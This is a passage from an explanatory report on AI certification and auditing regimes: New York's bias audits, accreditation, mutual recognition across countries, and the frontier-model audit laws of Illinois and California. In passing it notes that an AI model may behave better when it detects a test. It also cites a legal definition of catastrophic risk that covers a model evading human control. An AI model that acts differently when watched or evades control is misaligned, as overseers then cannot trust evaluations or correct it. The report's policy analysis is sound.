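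The city was slow to notice such problems. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among the same 32. Of the staff's test calls to the city's complaints line, 75% never reached the department.

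The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations. It has since gained a larger budget, more staff and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who focused early on algorithmic decisions, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). Stricter enforcement would probably produce more and better audits. It is harder to predict whether applicants would be treated more fairly, since employers could still publish a bad audit result and keep using the tool.

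### What the working schemes did differently

Audit results depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), by Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill, analysed nearly 17,000 inspections of factories that supply international brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the buyer did, and fewer when the same auditor had visited before. The study was observational, but its findings are consistent with the Gujarat trial.

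AI companies nearly always choose and pay their own assessors, and the number of assessors is growing. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted over 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market, although independent assessors are a fairly small part of it.

Certifiers' work also has to be checked. In Gujarat, auditors knew that another team might repeat any of their readings. People who relied on TÜV Rheinland's certification, by contrast, had to trust visits that PIP could prepare for. New York's comptroller did a similar check to the one in Gujarat, but two years late and only of the published documents.

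The problems an auditor can find depend on what the auditor can access. PIP's invoices could have exposed the fraud, and an AI developer's release logs could reveal versions that were released without testing. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the New York rules let the auditor or a standards body decide how to gain access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect. AI products add a difficulty that breast implants did not have, because several companies may have supplied the parts. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's working group found no well-developed scheme for deciding which company an auditor should approach to verify a given claim.

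The table compares three arrangements for AI with what the evidence favours.

| Condition | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Notified body under the AI Act | New York bias audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider picks and pays the assessor | No | No, though a public authority assesses biometric systems for police, immigration and asylum use | No |
| Others repeat the assessor's checks | Accreditation bodies observe some audits | Authorities can investigate, but no fixed share of cases | The city has reviewed some published summaries |
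| The assessor gets full access | The client may withhold code if the certifier can manage without it | Data, and the trained model as a last resort | Left largely to the auditor |
| The assessor pays for its mistakes | It must have insurance, but liability varies by country | It must have insurance, but liability varies by country | The law's fines are aimed at employers |
| The public sees the results | The certificate, but not the audit report | No general duty to publish test results | A summary, on the employer's website |

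None of the three comes close to the Gujarat rules. Notified bodies have the best access, but providers of most high-risk systems will not need to use one.

Liability is the most disputed condition. TRUSTe's terms forbade users to rely on its seal, so it earned a fee for each certificate and lost little when one was wrong. Edelman suggests making certifiers liable if they fail to take reasonable care. The objection is that certifiers might then refuse difficult clients or charge more than small companies can afford. In AI, there is also no agreement yet on what reasonable care involves. A negligence rule would work better once standards specify the tests, because a court could then check whether the certifier ran them.

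Published audits help only if people can use them. Gerchick and colleagues want every audit sent to the regulator and kept in one public place, in a machine-readable format. Otherwise, anyone comparing employers has to search for their reports one website at a time. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's group similarly complained that firms advising on ethical AI disclosed little about how they evaluate systems.

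### Does accreditation already solve the problem?

Certification bodies can reasonably reply that accreditation discourages lenient audits. Accredited certifiers must keep advice and certification separate, and assessors from the accreditation body watch their auditors at work. A certifier that sells lenient audits risks losing its accreditation and therefore its business. TRUSTe's seal had no comparable supervision. Each EU country has a single national accreditation body, and these bodies may not compete with each other for customers, so certifiers generally cannot choose a lenient one.

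These safeguards probably prevent much incompetence and the more blatant conflicts of interest. But auditors in Gujarat also needed the regulator's approval every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for false reports, and they still passed most of the readings that exceeded the limits. German authorities had likewise designated TÜV Rheinland as a notified body and supervised it.

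Under accreditation, clients can still choose and dismiss their certifiers. Accreditation also relies largely on reviewing files and observing audits, and auditors may be more careful than usual when they know they are being watched, much as an AI model may behave better when it detects a test. The Gujarat rechecks avoided this problem because auditors did not know which readings the second team would repeat.

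Accreditation bodies could add such rechecks without redesigning the market. If they had an independent laboratory repeat a random fifth of a certifier's product tests, and the certifier had wrongly passed ten systems, the laboratory would have an 89% chance of retesting at least one of them. The accreditation body could then look more closely at the certifier's other work. A levy on all certificates could pay for the laboratory, so that no client or certifier would be its customer.

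Rechecking an AI system is harder than taking a second sample of wastewater. The developer would have to preserve the exact version that the certifier tested, and the test would need to give similar results in different laboratories. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 may not involve a product test to repeat, but a second team could draw a new sample of releases and check whether the company had followed its own rules.

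Assigning assessors at random would go further but would meet more resistance. Developers could object that the assessor might not understand their product or might also work for a competitor. A regulator could address much of this concern by drawing from a short list of qualified assessors and letting the developer reject one for a stated conflict of interest. However, there are so few experienced AI auditors that the list for some products would have very few names.

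## Can one certificate be accepted in many countries?

Experienced AI auditors are scarce, and separate national rules make the shortage worse. A company that sells recruitment software in ten countries could face ten assessments of the same product, each requiring much the same documents. An accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may impress customers in all ten, but it rarely satisfies a legal requirement in any of them. For one certificate to meet legal requirements in several countries, their rules would have to overlap and their regulators would have to trust one another's assessors.

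### Rules that overlap and systems that connect

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Montreal research centre CEIMIA, defines *regulatory interoperability* as intentional overlap and consistency between rules. Countries can achieve it, for example, by building the same standard into their laws. CEIMIA's *Policy Brief* (2026) describes *technical interoperability* as the ability of AI systems and networks to function together.

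Technical compatibility and legal compatibility can each exist without the other. A Korean company's scheduling agent might be able to book meetings through a French calendar program even if EU law barred the agent from sale. Two countries with identical laws on recruitment software might have products that cannot read each other's files.

Faveri and colleagues want countries' rules to overlap because this makes trade easier, helps new companies enter a market and discourages *venue shopping*, in which a multinational picks the country with the most convenient rules. Companies already have a lot to track. Faveri and the law professor Gary Marchant have compiled datasets of more than 1,400 AI-related standards and over 200 American laws and regulations.

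The protocols that AI agents use to connect involve both kinds of interoperability. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 to give agents a common way to reach tools and data, such as a customer database. Google released Agent2Agent (A2A) in 2025 so that agents from different developers can find one another and divide up a task. A developer that uses A2A publishes an *agent card*, a file that lists the agent's name, provider and abilities, and explains how others must prove their identity to it.

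Suppose a standard required agents to act only with permissions that an identifiable person had granted. Under MCP's authorisation rules, an agent obtains an access token, a digital pass tied to particular permissions, and a company's customer database checks the token at each request. A token for a customer service assistant could let it read an account and propose a refund, but not pay one. An assessor could try to pay a refund with that token and check that the database refuses and logs the attempt. Assessors in Seoul and Paris could run the same test, and the company would not need a separate permission system for each country.

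But authorisation is optional in MCP, so using the protocol is not enough to meet such a requirement. The database also cannot check whether the person who granted a permission should have done so. If an employer gives an agent a token for rejecting job applicants, every technical check will succeed, even in a country whose law requires a person to decide.

### Four routes to acceptance abroad

Governments can combine the following routes, which differ in how much trust they demand.

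| Route | What countries have to agree on | What a company gains | What can still block acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical standards | The text of the requirements | One set of requirements to follow | Extra national rules, or distrust of foreign assessors |
| Published mapping | Which clauses cover the same subject | A list of evidence it can reuse | Regulators need not accept the evidence |
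| Mutual recognition | Which foreign assessors are competent | An assessor at home can check the product against foreign rules | The rules may still differ, and either side can end the agreement |
| Accredited certificates | How to supervise certifiers | Foreign buyers can rely on the certifier's competence | Laws that do not refer to accreditation |

Colombia has adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard, according to Baker McKenzie's *Colombia adopts the first certifiable international standard for AI systems*. China has a national standard with the same content. A company in either country can follow the same text, but the company still sets its own error limits.

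A mapping, or crosswalk, matches the clauses of one framework to those of another. In 2023, NIST and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority mapped NIST's AI Risk Management Framework to AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework. Mappings are cheap to produce and need no treaty. A company can use one to find out which of its documents will help with a second framework. But a mapping matches clauses by subject and usually shows little about how strict each framework is. For example, it could match a requirement for "appropriate human oversight" with a requirement that recruiters catch 90% of wrong rejections.

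Under mutual recognition, countries usually accept each other's assessors but keep their own requirements. A Japanese laboratory, for example, can test certain products against EU rules, and the EU accepts the result. Article 39 of the AI Act similarly allows a certification body in a country that has an agreement with the EU to do the work of a notified body for AI. The EU's older agreements with countries such as Japan and Australia cover products regulated long before the Act.

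Such agreements take time and can break down. The EU and the United States signed one in 1998 that covered inspections of drug factories, but American regulators did not finish evaluating the inspectorates of all the EU's member states until 2019. Switzerland lost its recognition for medical devices in May 2021, after wider talks with the EU collapsed. Swiss manufacturers then needed a representative in the EU, although their devices had not changed.

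The number of bilateral agreements also grows quickly as more countries take part. Linking every pair of *n* countries takes n(n − 1)/2 agreements, so ten countries need 45 and 20 countries need 190. A single joint agreement can replace them all. It also reduces the number of evaluations. With bilateral agreements, each of ten countries has to examine the assessors of the other nine, which makes 90 examinations. Under a joint agreement, a shared team can examine each country's assessors once, which makes ten. However, all ten countries have to accept the same terms, and one doubtful member can weaken everyone's confidence.

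### How far an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate travels

The Global Accreditation Cooperation (Global ACI), the network in which accreditation bodies evaluate one another, already has a joint agreement. Its rules on certificates come from the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), which recognised certificates at two levels. IAF's *Scopes* calls certificates "equally reliable" when their certifiers follow the same general rulebook, such as ISO/IEC 17021-1, and "equivalent" when the network has also listed the standard that the certified companies must meet.

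The information security standard ISO/IEC 27001 is on the IAF's final list, but ISO/IEC 42001 is not. IAF (2025) recommended that Global ACI carry over all schemes published by 31 December 2025, so the recommendation did not cover ISO/IEC 42001. In the summer of 2026, ANAB's *International Recognition* still did not list ISO/IEC 42001 among the American accreditation body's recognised scopes. The network therefore supports the claim that a foreign certifier is competent to audit management systems in general, but as of that summer it did not yet support the same claim for audits of AI management.

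Getting a standard recognised can take years. ISO published its anti-bribery standard, ISO 37001, in 2016. According to IAF's *GA Resolutions*, 24 accreditation bodies, including those of Britain, Singapore and the United States, gained recognition for it between the 2024 and 2025 assemblies.

By March 2026 the British Standards Institution (BSI) had added an American accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 to its British and Dutch ones, according to BSI (2026). This suggests that BSI does not consider one accreditation enough in every country, although it can also advertise that it was the first to hold all three.

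Global ACI is making accredited certificates easier to recognise by introducing a common mark. Its *Newsletter* gives 1 May 2027 as the target date, and UKAS tells holders to keep using the older marks in the meantime. The annual ISO Survey has also begun to count ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, so buyers can compare vendors' estimates with an official figure. Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* reports more than 3.28 million valid accredited certificates across all the standards it covers.

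### The WTO's rule on international standards

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, in force since 1995, pushes governments towards the same standards. Under Article 2.4, a government that needs a technical regulation must base it on relevant international standards, or the relevant parts of them, including standards that are nearly finished. The government may depart from a standard that would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate objective, such as protecting health or preventing deception.

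Governments that follow the rule get some legal protection. Under Article 2.5, a regulation is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade if it follows an international standard and serves one of the objectives named in the agreement. Article 6 requires governments to accept the results of foreign assessments whenever possible, but only if they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives equivalent assurance, so the importing country makes the final decision.

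In 2002, the WTO's Appellate Body sided with Peru in a case under Article 2.4 against an EU regulation that reserved the name "sardines" for one species, found mainly in European waters. An international food standard allowed sellers to use the name for other species with a qualifier, as in "Pacific sardines". But the Appellate Body also held that the complaining country has to prove that the international standard would be effective and appropriate.

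A country that challenged the EU for writing EN 18286 instead of relying on ISO/IEC 42001 would therefore have to prove that the ISO standard could achieve the AI Act's aims. That would be difficult, because the ISO standard defines risk differently and includes no duty to report serious incidents.

The rule has other limits for AI. It covers goods, while many companies sell AI as an online service, and the WTO's agreement on services has a weaker provision on international standards. Governments also disagree about whose standards count as international. EU law recognises those of ISO, IEC and the ITU. The United States relies on principles that a WTO committee adopted in 2000, including openness and consensus, and IEEE standards can also qualify under these. Enforcement has weakened too, because the WTO's Appellate Body stopped hearing appeals in December 2019, which has allowed some losing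 governments to block rulings by appealing them.

### Common Criteria for security products

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls, operating systems and smart cards. A manufacturer pays a laboratory to evaluate its product, and a national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. About 30 countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea but not China, have agreed to accept one another's certificates, though only some of them issue any. The issuing countries periodically check one another's certification bodies.

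Evaluations have seven levels of depth, from EAL1 to EAL7. The arrangement of 2000 recognised certificates up to EAL4, at which evaluators examine some of the source code. But manufacturers had a lot of freedom to choose what the evaluators would check, so a buyer who compared only the levels of two products could easily be misled. For example, Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in 2002 for an environment where users were well managed and not hostile, unlike on the internet.

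In 2012 the member countries agreed on a remedy, the *collaborative protection profile*, a shared set of requirements and tests that governments, manufacturers and laboratories write together for one type of product, such as firewalls. Common Criteria's *CCRA Vision Statement* records that all the countries supported the idea, but two opposed limiting recognition of other certificates to EAL2, a level at which evaluators don't need to see the source code.

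The limit became part of the current rules, which date from September 2014, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a page by Germany's information security office (BSI, not the British certifier with the same initials). Members recognise certificates based on a collaborative profile. They recognise other certificates only up to EAL2, though these may also cover procedures for fixing flaws. European countries still recognise one another's certificates at higher levels.

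The arrangement has saved manufacturers many repeated evaluations. However, its members took 14 years to correct a weakness in the original rules, and they have kept the right to refuse a certificate that conflicts with their own laws. AI certification could have the same problems. If a developer chooses both the properties to test and the conditions of use, countries with mutual recognition will accept certificates that few of their buyers interpret correctly. Mutual recognition of certificates for recruitment software would first require a shared profile that sets the properties and tests.

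### One audit for five medical device regulators

Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States run the Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP), which began as a pilot in 2014 and has operated fully since 2017. One audit checks a manufacturer against ISO 13485, the quality management standard for medical devices, and the extra requirements of each participating country where it sells. For example, the auditors check whether the manufacturer's procedures for reporting accidents meet each country's deadlines.

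The regulators supervise the auditing organisations and observe some of their audits. Auditors grade each unmet requirement on a common scale from 1 to 5. They must notify the regulators within five working days if they find any at grade 5 or more than two at grade 4. Every participating regulator can obtain the audit report, whereas an organisation audited against ISO/IEC 42001 usually decides who can read its report.

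Each country decides how to use the audit. Canada has required it since 2019 for all but the lowest-risk devices. The American regulator accepts it in place of routine inspections but can still inspect a factory if it suspects a problem. The other three countries use the audit reports as evidence in their approval decisions. None of the five has to allow a device onto its market because another did.

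This is probably the better model for AI, since the countries could share an audit without first agreeing on a single set of requirements. An AI version could combine an ISO/IEC 42001 audit with a European module on incident reporting and monitoring after sale, and a Korean module on whatever Korean law adds. Auditors would need to know several countries' laws, which would be difficult because the profession has few experienced members. Manufacturers also still choose and pay their auditor, so the programme has the same conflict of interest that distorted audits in Gujarat.

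Even MDSAP does not cover some of the largest markets. The EU takes part only as an observer and requires manufacturers to use its own notified bodies, and China is not a member. When MDSAP began, its five regulators already inspected medical device factories and had broadly similar ideas of what a good one looks like, an advantage that AI regulators lack.

### Where governments stand in 2026

Most large AI markets use international standards to some extent, but they give them very different legal weight.

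| Market | Use of international AI standards | Legal role of certificates |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Prefers them where they fit EU law, and otherwise writes its own | Notified bodies certify some high-risk systems; ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are voluntary |
| United States | Federal agencies use voluntary consensus standards where practical | ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are voluntary, while some states have their own audit laws |
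| China | Adopts ISO/IEC texts alongside compulsory standards of its own | ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are voluntary |
| South Korea | Cooperates with international bodies by law | Public bodies give priority to certified high-impact AI |
| Singapore | Maps its voluntary framework to foreign ones | Voluntary |

South Korea gives certification the most direct commercial value. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, directs providers of high-impact AI to try to obtain verification or certification in advance, and public bodies to prioritise verified or certified products. A state-run hospital could favour a certified diagnostic program, but private companies can still sell uncertified ones.

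Singapore has tried hardest to make its system fit with others, which makes sense for a small country that depends on trade. It started accrediting certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 on 17 February 2025 (Singapore Accreditation Council, *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme*, 2025), several months before the first British accreditation.

China uses international standards and also builds its own institutions. It has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025 under a compulsory national standard. In 2026 it hosted the founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. The testing company Nemko describes the organisation as a step towards standardised frameworks in the participating regions (Nemko Digital, *Global AI Cooperation*). European leaders would prefer to work through the UN. António Costa, the President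 of the European Council, told the UN General Assembly in September that the UN should play a "central role" in setting global standards, according to The Brussels Times' *EU calls for global AI rules and UN reform amid rising conflicts* (2026).

If ISO, the UN and the Shanghai organisation all produce requirements for AI, companies could end up with several competing global standards. That would defeat the purpose of a global standard, unless the organisations divide the work or adopt one another's texts.

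### The joint statement of September 2026

On 21 September 2026, the leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the President of the European Commission issued a joint statement on the most capable AI models. A 21st country had joined by the time the Dutch government published it the next day. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains three requests:

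- **Companies** should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation by qualified people who have enough access.
- **Governments and regional organisations** should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- **UN member states** should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

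Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa were among the signatories. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were missing. Most leading developers have their headquarters in countries that did not sign.

The statement has no legal force and includes no call for governments to accept one another's assessments. Common standards would help, but 21 countries could adopt the same test and each still insist on running it themselves.

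Seven weeks later, France, Japan and the United Kingdom did sign a related text, the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, dated 9 November 2026. Nine governments support it, as do nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The text published by the Government of the Netherlands (*Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026) commits the signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, supported by common technical standards. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them.

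The Paris text is more useful for certification, because a regulator can rely on a foreign test only after learning how the testers ran it. But it leaves "competent national authorities" to establish or recognise the safety standards themselves. The United States and China did not sign it either.

### What common requirements would gain and risk

Companies could save a lot of money. If an assessment cost €30,000, a company that needed one in each of ten countries would pay €300,000. With one core assessment at the same price and ten national supplements at €3,000 each, it would pay €60,000. The difference would matter little to a large developer, but it could determine whether a ten-person firm sells abroad at all. Poorer countries would also benefit, because a regulator with two AI specialists could use results from better-equipped laboratories.

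Common requirements would also leave companies with fewer places to avoid the rules. This matters more for models that people can download anywhere, or that can cause damage across borders, than for recruitment software. Strict rules in one country do little if the same model is available from a more lenient one, whereas a company that sells recruitment software in the EU has to obey the AI Act wherever its offices are.

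One objection is that countries will settle on whatever the least ambitious of them accepts. This is a real risk at ISO and IEC, where a minority can block a draft and vague wording can win that minority over. The retreat from EAL4 to EAL2 in the Common Criteria looks like an example, though it came with more specific tests for some products. A common minimum does little harm if countries can add their own requirements, as they do in MDSAP, but it does more if governments treat it as a maximum, perhaps because they fear a WTO complaint.

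Countries also disagree about rights, and technical standards can't resolve those disagreements. The EU's AI Act bans emotion recognition at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons, while many other countries allow it. Even if a program were certified as accurate at recognizing emotions from faces, an EU employer couldn't use it on staff outside those exceptions.

Early mistakes could also spread. Faveri and colleagues describe a trade-off for rule-makers. Writing new rules can improve on old ones but makes regulation more complicated, while copying existing rules keeps it simpler but entrenches whatever is copied. If ten countries cite the same edition of a standard in their laws, correcting an error means revising the standard and then updating ten laws.

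Repeated assessments can also catch unsound systems that a single assessment would miss, a benefit that companies rarely mention. Suppose each country's certifier wrongly passes 40% of unsound systems. If two countries assess a system separately, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 16% of unsound systems pass both assessments. With three countries, 6.4% pass all three. If every country accepts the first certificate, 40% still pass, and each mistake reaches all of their markets at once. PIP's breast implants spread in much this way, because one notified body's certificate allowed them to be sold throughout the EU.

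In practice, the assessors' mistakes would be related because they would use similar methods and see the same documents, so a second assessment would add less than if their mistakes were independent. Ten full assessments are a wasteful way to get that benefit. Countries that accept one another's certificates could instead recheck a random sample and alert the others when they find a fault.

### The same test with different pass marks

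A country can accept a foreign laboratory's measurement without accepting the foreign regulator's judgement of how much risk is tolerable. Suppose that in the test where 20 recruiters look for 200 wrong rejections, they catch 174, or 87%. If one country required 90% and another 80%, the software would fail in the first and pass in the second, but both countries could use the same test report.

For this to work, the certificate would need to state the measured result, its uncertainty (here roughly 82% to 92%, assuming the cases are independent), the software version and the kinds of applicants in the test. A regulator could then apply its own limit.

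| Countries can usually share | Each country has to decide |
|---|---|
| Definitions and formats for documents | Which uses of AI to ban |
| Test methods and ways to report uncertainty | How many errors to tolerate |
| Requirements for the competence of assessors | Which decisions a person must make |
| Categories for reporting incidents | Who pays when a certified system causes harm |

A test method can also contain political choices, so the division is imperfect. New York's bias audits compare applicants by race and sex. French law tightly restricts the collection of data on race, so an employer in Paris may be unable to supply the figures a New York audit uses. An international committee could standardise how to calculate the gap between two groups, but each country would have to choose which groups to compare and what data employers may collect.

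Incident reports are probably the easiest place to start. Regulators can agree on what counts as a serious incident and what a report must include without agreeing on the penalty. A Korean regulator could then learn within days that a product certified in Singapore had failed in Canada, and decide for itself whether to suspend sales.

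## Who should certify the most capable AI models?

Most leading developers are based in the United States, where no federal law requires an outside assessment before a company releases a frontier model. By December 2026, four arrangements had emerged as alternatives: a body run by the developers, private auditors recognised by a state, a government institute that tests models before release, and voluntary promises to hire auditors. Illinois has gone furthest in law and will require yearly audits from 2028.

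### The case for each arrangement

In July 2026, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis called for a frontier-model standards body that would create benchmarks for abilities in sensitive areas such as cybersecurity, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026). Supporters of a developer-run body argue that only the industry can pay for and staff this work. Testing a frontier model takes a lot of computing power, and the people who can do it well could earn high salaries building such models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that Hassabis wrote that funding should "likely mostly come from industry". A private body could also change a test within weeks of a new attack, while a legislature might need a year.

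Supporters of private auditors point to accounting. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* argues that large accounting firms risk their reputation on every set of accounts they approve, and that one fraud can destroy an auditor, as the Enron scandal destroyed Arthur Andersen. Competing firms can also examine many developers at once, under contracts that protect trade secrets. But Andersen approved Enron's accounts despite the risk to its reputation, and Congress responded in 2002 by creating a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies.

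A government institute takes no fees from the companies it tests. Its staff can use classified knowledge about biological weapons or cyberattacks that no private auditor could obtain. Such institutes include UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Department of Commerce. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary government review of new frontier models.

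Voluntary pledges need no legislation, so auditors can start work while lawmakers are still debating, and the first audits can show what a later law should require. A company that ignores its pledge may also face some legal risk, since American consumer protection law prohibits deceptive public statements.

### Illinois requires a yearly audit

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers. The law's audit requirement applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up with an equally capable model but revenue below that threshold does not need an audit.

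The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each of these large developers to publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, a document that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades human control. The audit therefore does not cover bias or everyday errors.

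The auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework and met related duties, such as publishing a transparency report with each new model. The Act does not require the auditor to test any model. The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations, assess internal controls and describe the method and evidence.

An auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or hiring experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors may lack knowledge of AI safety and AI researchers may lack audit experience or independence. The developer chooses and pays the auditor but cannot make payment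 depend on the result. An auditor that hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. The Gujarat trial reduced this incentive by assigning auditors at random and paying them from a central fund.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The developer may remove trade secrets and material that could endanger security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. The Act entitles officials who ask to see the report only to a version "with redactions", so the attorney general might be unable to read the passage that explains a serious failure. But the Act also exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from freedom of information requests, so legislators seem to have expected officials to obtain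 some of them, perhaps during a lawsuit.

The audit has no pass mark, and a bad report does not stop a developer from releasing a model. The attorney general can sue a developer that breaks its own framework, skips the audit or makes misleading statements about its compliance. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $3 million fine is 0.6% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million and 0.015% for one that takes in $20 billion, so embarrassment will probably deter large developers more than the fine.

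### California regulates the auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on auditors on 9 September 2026, but neither requires developers to hire one. In *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Sen. Jerry McNerney's office presents the first, SB 813, as California taking the lead because Washington is "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's risks.

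The final text of *SB 813*, reproduced by GovBuddy (2026), requires California's Government Operations Agency to write criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating *independent verification organisations*, auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider their technical staff, methods, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. It must also write procedures for suspending or removing them, for example after a misleading audit report or a lapse in cybersecurity. Designated organisations will report each year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and changes in their funding, but they do not have to publish their audits.

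A developer's main legal incentive to hire an auditor is that the audit can serve as evidence in a lawsuit. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer could use a good audit to show that it took care, but a victim could presumably use a bad one to show that the developer knew about a fault.

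The second law creates a register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or carry out an audit of AI controls needed for compliance with California law without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registration is much weaker than a licence because the law sets no exam or minimum experience. To register, an auditor must pay a fee and submit a description of its services, its qualifications and the standards it uses. The people who carry out an audit must together have the necessary skills. The agency can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

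The independence rules bar registered auditors from auditing their own work and from assigning anyone who held a relevant job at the client in the previous 12 months. An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after an audit. The final law prohibits seeking or accepting such a job only while taking part in the audit, so an auditor could join the client soon afterward. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead.

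Virginia has only ordered a study. HB 797 (Virginia General Assembly, *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts*, 2026) required a legislative commission to report by 1 November 2026 on whether a framework for independent verification organisations is feasible. The commission had to examine whether risk can be measured, what standards exist and what the framework would cost. It had to consider licensing only if it recommended a framework.

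| | Illinois | California | Virginia |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is audited | A large developer's compliance with its framework and related duties | AI controls or risks, if a company orders an audit | Nothing yet |
| Who may audit | A competent firm with no financial interest in the developer | Registered auditors from 2029 for state-law audits; the state may also designate expert organisations | The study may propose rules |
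| What is published | A summary and a redacted report | Auditors' registration details, but not audit reports | No audits to publish |
| What a bad result leads to | Possible fines, but no ban on release | No penalty under these two laws, but possible use in court | Nothing |

### Auditing a company against its own promises

Safety audits work best when they check against a defined set of expectations, as Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive. There is no agreed technical standard for how safe a frontier model must be, so the Illinois auditor will use the developer's framework instead.

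The auditor has to restate each promise so that evidence can confirm or contradict it. Suppose a developer's framework says that before releasing any new model, the developer will test whether it can help with biological weapons, add safeguards if volunteers complete more than 5% of the test tasks with the model's help, and get a named executive's approval. The auditor can list the year's releases from the engineering logs, find the test report for each, recalculate the success rate from the raw results, and ask the executive what information they had when they approved the release. A test completed two days after release breaks the promise, even if the result is good.

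None of this shows whether 5% was a sensible limit. Suppose the developer releases a model with a rate of 6% and no extra safeguards, while a competitor with a limit of 30% releases one with a rate of 25%. Only the developer has broken its own framework, although the competitor's model helped about four times as often. Clean audit reports from two developers may therefore reflect very different levels of safety, as may two ISO/IEC 42001 certificates.

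Illinois also fines developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. The Act limits this by requiring each framework to cover ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safeguards and the use of outside assessors. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the change with a justification within 30 days, so journalists and competitors can see when it drops a promise. But the Act sets no minimum threshold or safeguard for any of the subjects.

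Auditors could still improve the frameworks. American accountants may give an opinion only if the criteria are relevant, objective, measurable and complete. An accountant asked to confirm that a developer took "appropriate precautions" should insist on clearer wording or refuse the job. Clearer wording would make the promises easier to check, but the developer would still choose how demanding they were.

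### A self-regulator without a law behind it

In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering an independent body to check the safety of AI models with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* says that the industry and the administration could soon agree on a body like FINRA.

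According to a report by The Information, relayed in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a draft executive order stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on a standards body. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reported later that month that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. It would set standards for testing before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. Nobody had explained how it would enforce these standards.

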